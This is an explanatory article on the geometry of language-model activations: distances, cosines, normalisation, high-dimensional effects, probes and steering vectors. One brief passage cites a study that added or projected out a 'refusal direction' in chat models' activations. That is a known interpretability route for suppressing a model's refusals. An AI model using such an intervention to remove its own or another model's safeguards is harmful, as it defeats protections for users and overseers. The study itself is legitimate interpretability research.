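# Geometric intuitions for neural network activations: distance, direction and dimensionality reduction

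## Activations as points and arrows

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights are set during training and are the same for every input. To learn what information a network holds about its input, researchers often treat each list of activations as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, then look for clusters, lines, circles and angles. Brain researchers do much the same with recordings of neurons. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews work on both brains and artificial networks that uses a "neural state space" with one coordinate per neuron or unit.

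A cluster or circle in activation space may come from the model, the chosen distance measure, the method used to project the space into two dimensions, or effects that appear in almost any data with thousands of dimensions. To tell these apart, one has to know what the points are, what the network does with them, and which measurements come from outside the network.

### From a layer to a vector

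Suppose a layer receives the input (1, 2, 2), and one of its units has the weights (2, 3, 6). The unit multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the products: 1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6 = 20. A second unit, with weights (1, −2, 1), gets −1 from the same input. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so with ReLU this two-unit layer outputs (20, 0). A layer with d units outputs a list of d numbers, called its activation vector for that input, and d is the layer's width.

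The meaning of a point in a cloud of activations depends on what the analyst saved. For an image network, each point usually represents one image. Chung and Abbott describe photographs of dogs of many breeds, seen from many angles and at many sizes. Each photograph gives one point, and together the points form a dog cloud that the network has to separate from the cat cloud.

For a language model, a point is usually one token (a word or a piece of a word) at one layer, in one particular text. The same token gets different vectors in different contexts, but a model that processes text from left to right can use only the context before the token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". A left-to-right model has exactly the same vector at "it" in both sentences,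 because everything up to that word is the same. The vectors first differ at the last word, so an analyst who collected activations at "it" could not learn from them whether the word refers to the chicken or the road.

Many studies represent each prompt as a single point, using either the vector at the last token or the average of the vectors over all the tokens. The average is a convenient summary, but it may not equal the network's activation vector at any position.

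### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep one running vector for each token. It starts as a row of the embedding table, a learned table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary (some designs add a second vector for the token's position). The model then applies a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer works on each token separately. Each part computes a vector of width d and adds it to the running vector. After L blocks the result is

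x_L = x_0 + (the L attention outputs) + (the L feedforward outputs).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers take their input from it through linear maps and add their output back. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. It therefore helps to picture activations as arrows as well as points, with each layer attaching a new arrow to the tip of the last.

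Widths vary a good deal between models. The smallest version of GPT-2 (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*) has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, according to the study notes *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*. *Gemma* (2024) lists Google's Gemma-2B with 18 layers and a width of 2,048, and Gemma-7B with a width of 3,072. Gemma 2 2B, a different model from the next generation, has a width of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Those figures match the parameter counts in *Gemma 2* (2024), which lists 590,118,912 numbers in the embedding table, or 256,128 rows of 2,304. According to Elhage and colleagues, the widths of large models can reach the tens of thousands.

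Even a short text yields many points. Ten tokens in GPT-2 small give 130 residual stream vectors, because each token has a starting vector and another after each of the 12 blocks.

A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the nonlinear function in a feedforward layer acts on each hidden unit separately, so a rotation there would change the result. This makes single hidden units more likely to have a meaning of their own.

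### Length, angle and distance

The basic measurements need only arithmetic. Let a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 3, 6).

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The unit above performed this calculation, so a · b = 20. The norm ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Here ‖a‖ = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and ‖b‖ = √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7.

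Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, which equals the norm of their difference. Since b − a = (1, 1, 4), the distance is √18, or about 4.24.

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms. Here it is 20 / (3 × 7) ≈ 0.952, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. It doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, and it ranges from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) arrows, to −1 for opposite ones.

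The projection of b onto a is the shadow that b casts on the line through a. The formula is (a · b / ‖a‖²) a, which gives 20/9 × (1, 2, 2) ≈ (2.22, 4.44, 4.44), an arrow of length 6.67. Subtracting this projection from b leaves about (−0.22, −1.44, 1.56), which is perpendicular to a. Projection thus splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it.

Now add a third vector, c = (2, 2, 1), and ask which of b and c is more like a.

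| Measured against a | b = (2, 3, 6) | c = (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 20 | 8 |
| Euclidean distance | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.952 | 0.889 |
| Distance after rescaling all three to length 1 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

By distance the nearest neighbour of a is c, by a wide margin. By cosine it is b, which points in nearly the same direction as a but is more than twice as long. One identity explains the disagreement:

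‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b.

The distance between two activation vectors depends on their lengths as well as their dot product. If all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

The same effect appears in real data. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "cherry", "digital" and "information" occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and between "digital" and "cherry" it is about 0.02. Yet "digital" is closer to "cherry" in Euclidean distance (about 2,404, compared with about 2,833 to "information"), because "information" is a much more frequent word and so has a longer vector.

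Cosine also has a weakness, because it depends on where the origin is. Subtracting (1, 1, 1) from a, b and c leaves every distance between them unchanged but lowers the cosine between a and c from 0.889 to 0.5. Subtracting the average activation before computing cosines can therefore change the similarities considerably. All these formulas also work for activations with 768 or 2,048 numbers, although high dimension changes which values count as large or small.

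### What the network itself computes

A transformer uses only some of these measurements. Its feedforward layers use dot products. Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the (normalised) stream vector with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies a second vector, its output weights, by that function's value. The layer adds these scaled output vectors to the stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some units have input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity. Such a unit subtracts roughly the direction it responds to, and they suggest that it may clear old information from the stream.

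Attention also compares vectors by dot product, but it transforms them first. One weight matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and another turns each available token's vector into a key. The score for a pair is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much of each token's information the layer adds to the current token's stream. In the original 2017 transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and each query and key had only 64, as Jurafsky and Martin note. Because the two matrices differ, two tokens with almost identical stream vectors can still get a low attention score.

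Before these steps, the model normalises the stream vector. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the first two steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's projection onto (1, 1, …, 1). The remaining vector has norm √d × σ, because σ² is the average of its d squared coordinates, so dividing by σ gives every vector norm √d. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and the Gemma models use, leaves out the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, ‖x‖/√d. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that this division rescales the original vector onto a sphere of radius √d, before the gain is applied.

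On the small vectors above, RMSNorm without its gain leaves the cosine between a and c at 0.889. LayerNorm turns a into about (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) and c into (0.71, 0.71, −1.41), which changes their cosine to −0.5. The effect is exaggerated in this example because LayerNorm removes one of only three directions, compared with one of 768 in GPT-2 small. But the angles an analyst measures in the raw stream can still differ from the angles between the vectors the next layer receives. The gain can change the angles again, because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

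Normalisation also removes length, so doubling a stream vector just before a layer would barely change the layer's output. Length still matters when that output is added to the stream. Adding a perpendicular arrow of length 1 turns a, which has norm 3, by about 18 degrees, but turns b, which has norm 7, by only about 8 degrees.

At the end, the model normalises the last stream vector once more and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector. In Gemma, these output vectors are the rows of the embedding table. The dot products are called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Suppose a were the final vector after normalisation, and b and c the output vectors of two competing tokens. The logits would be 20 and 8, and b's token would get a probability of 0.999994, even though b is three times as far from a as c is.

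Nothing in this list computes the Euclidean distance between two activations; analysts introduce that measure. For instance, one method that Ferrando and colleagues describe estimates how much each token contributed to an attention output from how close that token's weighted vector lies to the output, although the attention layer itself only adds the vectors. Distance can still be a reasonable proxy for what the network does, under conditions that one can check. The identity above implies that if all the output vectors had the same norm, the token with the highest logit would also be the one whose output vector lies nearest to the activation. This is not guaranteed when the norms differ.

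### Tools for finding and using directions

Analysts also look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a feature from the dot product of an activation with a learned probe vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of probes on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my" or "your" stones reached 99%.

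A difference-in-means vector is the average activation over inputs that have a feature, minus the average over inputs that lack it. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The steering vector may well be a difference-in-means vector, but it is a different kind of object from a probe vector.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and it contained a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues describe how turning that unit up shifted the model's text towards the topic of the bridge.

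## How a space of thousands of dimensions differs from ordinary space

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, and random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Someone used to ordinary space can easily mistake these effects for something the network learned. Random points are a good starting point because we can calculate how they behave and use the results as a null baseline, which is the value a measurement takes when the data contain no learned structure.

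### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can take the first to be (1, 0, …, 0) and the second to be a random unit vector. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the first coordinate has mean 0, and its standard deviation is the square root of 1/d.

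| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations | Chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.17 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.058 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 4.5 | 0.0006% |

Two random vectors in three dimensions have a cosine at least 0.1 away from zero about 90% of the time, but in 2,048 dimensions this happens only about six times in a million. A cosine of 0.1 is still a weak relationship, because the vectors are 84 degrees apart and only 1% of each one's squared length lies along the other.

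The largest cosine expected by chance also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose an analyst compares one direction with all 256,128 rows of Gemma 2 2B's embedding table, in 2,304 dimensions. Even if the rows pointed in random directions, the largest cosine would typically be almost 0.1.

Published bounds on the cosine between random directions can be much weaker than the actual figures. Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that in 100,000 dimensions at least 90% of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.1. The standard deviation there is about 0.003, so a pair outside that range would be more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Because random directions are nearly perpendicular, a space with d dimensions also has room for far more than d almost perpendicular directions, which is why a network might be able to store more features than it has dimensions.

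### Random points lie in a thin shell

Now let the lengths vary as well. Draw each of d coordinates independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The resulting points form a Gaussian cloud. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean d and variance 2d. To get from the squared norm to the norm itself, write

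‖x‖ − √d = (‖x‖² − d) / (‖x‖ + √d).

The denominator is close to 2√d, so the variance of the norm is close to 2d / 4d = 1/2. The norm grows like √d, but its standard deviation stays at about 0.71. In 2,048 dimensions, nearly every point lies at a distance between 43 and 47.5 from the centre. Wegner checked this by simulating 100 points at a time. The average norm was 10.10 in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 0.54, and 1,000.03 in a million dimensions, with a variance of 0.44.

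Few points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud lie near its centre, even though the cloud is densest there, because that region has so little volume. *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* shows that shrinking a d-dimensional shape by a factor of 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d. The inner part of a ball, out to 90% of its radius, therefore holds 73% of the volume in three dimensions but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it in 300. For the Gaussian cloud, the share of points at distance r from the centre is proportional to r^(d−1) × e^(−r²/2). The first factor reflects the growing volume and the second the falling density, and their product peaks at r = √(d − 1).

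In a three-dimensional cloud, about 14% of the points lie within a distance of √d/2 from the centre, where d is the number of dimensions. In 300 dimensions, the share is below 10⁻⁴¹. The average of a high-dimensional cloud is therefore in a region that contains practically none of the cloud's points.

Real activations also have fairly constant norms. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured them in seven language models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192, using 40 prompts that call for a one-token answer. The standard deviation of the norms was 2.3–3.6% of their average. The activations therefore lie in a thin shell, though it is 2.3 to 3.2 times as thick as independent coordinates would produce.

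### Distances crowd around one value

The difference between two Gaussian points has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so the expected squared distance between them in d dimensions is 2d. The distance itself is close to √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. In 300 dimensions, it is 24.5 ± 1. In three dimensions, the standard deviation is almost the same, at 0.95, but the average is only about 2.3, so distances vary by about 40% of their average, compared with 4% in 300 dimensions. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, simulated 10,000 distances in each case and found none below 20 in 300 dimensions.

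Nearest neighbours can be unreliable in high dimensions. Among 10,000 Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, the nearest to a typical point is about 21 away and the farthest about 28. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a little noise can change which point is nearest, and that a few points, called hubs, may become the nearest neighbours of many others.

The classic general result comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. Fix the number of data points, draw them independently from one distribution, and draw a query point independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point. Suppose that, as the dimension grows,

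variance of (D² / average D²) → 0.

The theorem also holds for other fixed positive powers of D. Under this condition, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. The Gaussian cloud meets the condition because its squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d, so the quantity above is 8d / (2d)² = 2/d, which tends to 0 as d grows.

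The condition can hold even when the coordinates aren't independent. In one of the paper's examples, each coordinate equals half the previous one plus a new random number, whose range grows from one coordinate to the next. All the coordinates are correlated, but the condition still holds. It fails when every coordinate is a copy of the first, which puts all the points on a diagonal line. The squared distance between two points is then d times the squared gap in one coordinate. Dividing by the average squared distance cancels d, so the variance of the ratio doesn't shrink as d grows. Adding coordinates makes distances more alike only if the new coordinates bring in enough new variation.

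A theorem about a limit doesn't give the rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million points. In one dimension, with independent uniform coordinates, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far. The correlated example gave almost the same curve. Points confined to a plane kept the same contrast between nearest and farthest distances as two-dimensional data, even in a 100-dimensional space.

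### A different norm changes less than it seems to

The difficulty of telling near points from far ones in high dimensions may come from using Euclidean distance. It belongs to the L_k family of distances, which raise each absolute coordinate difference to the power k, add the results and take the k-th root. L2 is Euclidean distance, and L1, or Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute differences. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, prove that the gap between the farthest and nearest points scales as d^(1/k − 1/2), where d is the number of dimensions. The gap grows like √d for L1, stays bounded for L2 and shrinks to zero for L3 and above.

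The larger gap under L1 overstates its advantage, because L1 distances are also much larger overall. Relative contrast, the gap divided by the nearest distance, falls as 1/√d for all of these norms. For uniform coordinates, the norm changes only a constant factor, √(1/(2k + 1)), which gives L1 about 29% more contrast than L2. L1 still had the higher relative contrast in 98.2% of trials with ten random points in 100 dimensions. Values of k below 1 increase contrast further.

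More contrast among random points doesn't mean that the nearest one is a better match. Another drawback of L1 for activations is that it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector (3, 4) to (5, 0) changes its L1 length from 7 to 5, while its Euclidean length stays at 5. The residual stream's axes may not have any individual meaning, so an analyst who uses L1 there needs a reason to prefer those axes.

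### Random projection and its limits

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped to far fewer dimensions while the distances between them stay nearly the same. To map any n points from d dimensions to k, one multiplies each point by a matrix of k rows and d columns, filled with independent standard normal numbers, and divides the result by √k. In Wegner's version, for a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, if k is at least 48 ln(n) / ε², then with probability at least 1 − 1/n every pairwise distance is multiplied by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

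The proof uses the thin shell:

1. Take the difference v between two of the points. Each row of the matrix produces the dot product of v with a random Gaussian vector, which is a normal random number with standard deviation ‖v‖.
2. The projected difference, divided by ‖v‖, is therefore a Gaussian point in k dimensions before the division by √k. Its norm is close to √k, so the rescaled length is close to the original one. The chance of an error above ε is at most 2e^(−kε²/16).
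3. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is at most n² × e^(−kε²/16). The stated value of k makes this n² × n⁻³ = 1/n.

The argument doesn't depend on d or on how the points are arranged, because all the randomness is in the matrix, so the lemma also holds for correlated and clustered activations. The required k grows slowly with the number of points. Going from 10,000 points to a million raises it by only 50%.

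For 10,000 points and a 10% tolerance, the formula gives 48 × 9.21 / 0.01, or about 44,200 dimensions, far more than the widest model in Guda's sample has. But the constant 48 is larger than necessary. The rescaled length has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k), so with k = 2,000 a 10% error is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean. The chance of at least one such error among the 50 million pairs is then between 1% and 2%, so about 2,000 dimensions are enough. Projecting to 2,000 dimensions would barely compress Gemma 2 2B's activations, and GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions.

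Two dimensions are far too few to preserve distances under a random projection. The ratio of projected to original squared distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so only e^(−0.81) − e^(−1.21), or about 15%, of distances stay within 10% of their true value, and 22% shrink to less than half of it.

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, the usual methods for plotting activations, fit the plot to the data instead of projecting at random, so the lemma doesn't cover them. But among any four points on a plane, the largest distance is at least √2 ≈ 1.41 times the smallest, which is the ratio in a square. If four points are equally far apart in the original space, a plot that kept every distance correct to within 10% would have a ratio of at most 1.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.22. No two-dimensional plot can therefore be that accurate for four such points, let alone 10,000. It can still show something true about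 the data, but it can't preserve most of the distances.

### Real activations have fewer effective dimensions

Apart from the lemma, the calculations so far used d coordinates that vary independently and by equal amounts. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and their coordinates are correlated.

A small change to the thin-shell calculation shows the effect. Rotate a centred Gaussian cloud so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and call their variances λ₁, …, λ_d. The squared norm now has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². Relative to the squared mean, the variance is 2Σλ² / (Σλ)², where the equal-variance cloud had 2/d. The quantity

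(Σλ)² / Σλ²

has therefore taken the place of d. It is called the participation ratio. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one direction varies. It also replaces d, approximately, in the formula for the cosine's standard deviation.

Beyer and colleagues give an example in which the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i. It meets their condition, so distances eventually concentrate as the number of coordinates grows. But with 2,048 coordinates, the participation ratio is only about 41. The standard deviation of a random cosine is roughly 0.15, nearly seven times the value for equal variances, so a cosine of 0.1 is again unremarkable.

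Measured values can be lower still. Guda removed from each activation the part along the predicted token's output vector, then computed the participation ratio across prompts. It was about 4 for prompts with one-token answers and about 22 for open-ended ones. The number of prompts limits the ratio, since 40 points can vary around their average in at most 39 directions, but 4 is well below that limit. The ratio also depends on which prompts are used, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

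A large component shared by all the activations could reconcile this with the thin shell that Guda found in the same kind of model. A centred Gaussian cloud with four effective dimensions would have norms that vary by more than 30%, but the measured spread was at most 3.6%. Suppose instead that every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 100 and a perpendicular vector whose length ranges from 15 to 25. The norms then range only from 101.1 to 103.1. Guda notes that a few coordinates with very large, nearly constant values can dominate the norm of real activations. A thin shell is therefore poor evidence that many coordinates vary independently.

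A shared component also raises cosines. If two activations have nothing else in common, their cosine equals the fraction of squared length that the shared component contributes. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) averaged cosines over random pairs of activations and found values well above zero in many text, speech and image transformers. In the speech models, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. Under the 1/√d rule, a cosine of 0.2 in 2,048 dimensions is nine standard deviations above zero, but in those models it is ordinary for an unrelated pair. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which subtracting the average activation removed nearly all of this effect. A fairer null baseline for a cosine is the spread of cosines among random pairs of the same model's activations, with the average activation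 subtracted from each activation.

### Clusters that distances barely reveal

Clustering is the other main way data can differ from a single random cloud. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argued in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that the case against nearest neighbours in high dimensions rests on "over-restrictive assumptions". Beyer and colleagues had themselves made an exception for queries that fall inside a well-formed cluster. Clusters can also be easy to separate even when the distances between individual points are nearly equal.

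If two Gaussian clusters in 2,048 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance s apart, then two points from the same cluster are about √4,096 = 64 apart. Two points from different clusters are about √(4,096 + s²) apart. One way to classify the points is to project them onto the line through the two centres and cut halfway between the centres.

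| Separation of centres (s) | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Points on the wrong side of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.00 | 64.03 | 16% |
| 6 | 64.00 | 64.28 | 0.13% |
| 20 | 64.00 | 67.05 | practically none |

Individual distances vary by about 1, so at a separation of 6 a single distance is almost useless for telling whether two points belong together. The projection still sorts nearly all the points correctly, because it keeps the noise from only one direction, while a distance adds up noise from all 2,048. Its success depends on the separation relative to the noise along that one direction.

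Extra dimensions can even make clusters easier to separate. Suppose two clusters differ by only 0.2 in every coordinate. A cut on one coordinate puts 46% of points on the wrong side, hardly better than guessing. But the distance between the centres is 0.2 × √d, which is 0.35 in three dimensions and 9.05 in 2,048, while the standard deviation of the noise along the line joining them stays at 1. A cut halfway along that line therefore misplaces 43% of points in three dimensions but only about three in a million in 2,048. The ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster distances stays fixed as d grows, so Beyer and colleagues' condition fails. With 100,000 such coordinates, between-cluster distances would be about 452 and within-cluster distances about 447, and even raw distances would separate the clusters.

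All this assumes that the analyst knows the right line, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it, for instance with a difference-in-means vector from n labelled examples per group. Sampling error adds a random vector of length about √(2d/n) to the estimate. With d = 2,048 and ten examples per group, the added vector has length about 20, much longer than a true separation of 6, and a cut along the estimated direction misclassifies about 20% of new points. With a thousand examples per group, the misclassification rate falls to roughly 0.2%.

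The same error can make clusters appear where none exist. If you draw twenty points from one Gaussian cloud in 2,048 dimensions and split them at random into two groups of ten, the group averages will be about 20 apart. The groups, projected onto the line through those averages, will form two clumps with a wide gap between them, each with a standard deviation of about 1. New points from the same cloud, projected onto the same line, would form a single clump in the middle of the gap.

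## What a direction can mean, and how many can fit

Researchers have reported directions in activation space for gender, sentiment, truth and many other features. This work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, all but five of them published after 2022. They credit the term's popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and others.

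The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and it is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version covers only some features and is hard to refute, because a result for one feature in one model may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that found linear representations for pairs that often appear together in text, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their CEOs.

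The word "direction" is also ambiguous. It can mean a displacement between activations, a readout that measures a feature, or one of the parts that add up to an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes claims that use the word in these ways, among others.

### Displacements

A displacement is a constant offset between paired activations. The best-known examples come from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and others found that "king" minus "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". To complete the analogy "man is to woman as king is to …", one computes woman − man + king and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

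Vector arithmetic on word embeddings solves analogies for some relations but fails for many others. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one. A difference-in-means vector is also a difference between two vectors, but each is the average of a group of inputs, and the two groups need not form pairs.

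Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain how training a model to predict the next token can produce constant displacements. With h for the final activation and u for a token's output vector, the difference between two logits gives the log of the odds between the tokens:

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · (u_king − u_queen).

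Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then the two offsets, u_king − u_queen and u_man − u_woman, have the same dot product with the activation in each of those contexts, so any difference between them is perpendicular to all of these activations.

Equal odds in every such context is a demanding condition. Jiang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, can line up the offsets without it, but only for a simplified part of the training task with the context vectors held fixed. Their theory covers only the vectors at the model's output, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that middle layers have such directions.

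### Readouts and additive codes

A readout is a probe vector w whose dot product with an activation, w · h, gives the value of a feature. An additive code is a claim about the whole activation:

h = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Here b is a constant vector, each a is the vector of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength in the current input. Any activation can be written this way by using the coordinate axes as feature vectors, so the formula alone places almost no restriction on activations. It becomes a substantive claim when we also require that only a few strengths are non-zero for any one input and that each strength tracks a meaningful property.

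In an additive code, raising one feature's strength by 1 while holding the others fixed always moves the activation by the same displacement, that feature's vector. This doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the strengths. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat linear recovery as a separate requirement in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* and illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy".

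Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 1 has the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Using the feature vectors themselves as probes gives the wrong strengths, because each dot product also includes part of the other feature's strength. The dot product with the cat vector is 2.6 instead of 2, and with the happy vector it is 2.2 instead of 1.

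Making each probe perpendicular to the other feature's vector solves this. The cat probe (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the cat vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the happy vector. The happy probe (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 0 with the cat vector and 1 with the happy vector. Applied to (2.6, 0.8), the probes return exactly 2 and 1. Each probe is about 37 degrees away from the vector of the feature it reads.

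### What happens when the coordinates change

Networks routinely stretch coordinates, for instance through the learned gains in their normalisation layers. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah. A displacement v, which is the difference between two activations, then becomes Av. Feature vectors are also multiplied by A, and the features' strengths stay the same. To keep giving the same readings, a probe w must be replaced by a probe w′ that satisfies w′ · (Ah) = w · h for every h, so w′ is w multiplied by the inverse transpose of A rather than by A.

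If A doubles the second coordinate, for example, the second coordinate of each feature vector doubles, but that of each probe halves:

| | Original coordinates | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cat vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Happy vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.6) |
| Cat probe | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.375) |
| Happy probe | (0, 1.25) | (0, 0.625) |
| Activation | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 1.6) |
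| Cat and happy readings | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Cosine between feature vectors | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The change preserves the readings but not the angle between the features, because angles depend on the choice of inner product. For a pure rotation, the inverse transpose of A is A itself, so probes and displacements change in the same way, which makes it easy to forget that they are different kinds of object. Shifting the origin doesn't affect displacements and changes only a probe's constant term, if it has one.

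Yao and colleagues point to a study of refusal in chat models that used one difference-in-means vector in two ways. The researchers added the vector to activations, and the effect of adding it depends on its length. They also removed each activation's projection onto the vector, which depends only on the line the vector lies along. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about the "refusal direction".

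### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

Adding the cat vector raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding a multiple of the cat probe, in this case (0.64, −0.48), also raises the cat reading by 1, but it lowers the happy reading by 0.6. The probe is tilted away from "happy" so that happiness doesn't affect the cat reading, and adding it therefore makes the text less happy.

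Standard training methods produce this tilt. If happiness varies equally among texts with and without cats, it cancels out of the two group averages, and the difference in means points along the cat vector. A classifier such as logistic regression treats the variation in happiness as noise and turns its probe to avoid it, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain. They show that with unlimited data, and the same covariance matrix Σ within both groups, logistic regression finds the direction

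Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means).

Multiplying a displacement by the inverse covariance matrix converts it into a readout. When other noise is small, this turns the cat vector into a multiple of the cat probe.

Difference in means has its own weakness. If the cat texts in the sample are happier on average, the vector will include some of the happy vector, and steering with it will change both features.

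A probe can also use information that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the 128 directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers.

The effect of steering also depends partly on how well a concept aligns with the model's output layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the concept of a continent was well aligned with the output layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers were poorly aligned, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

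Probe vectors sometimes work for steering. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives examples in which adding or subtracting probe weights changed a model's description of an image as intended. We would expect this if the probe overlaps enough with the feature's vector and the side effects are small. But a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that its vector will also work for steering, so this has to be tested by experiment.

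### Storing more features than dimensions

Text probably involves far more concepts than a model has dimensions. Superposition would let a network store them anyway, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

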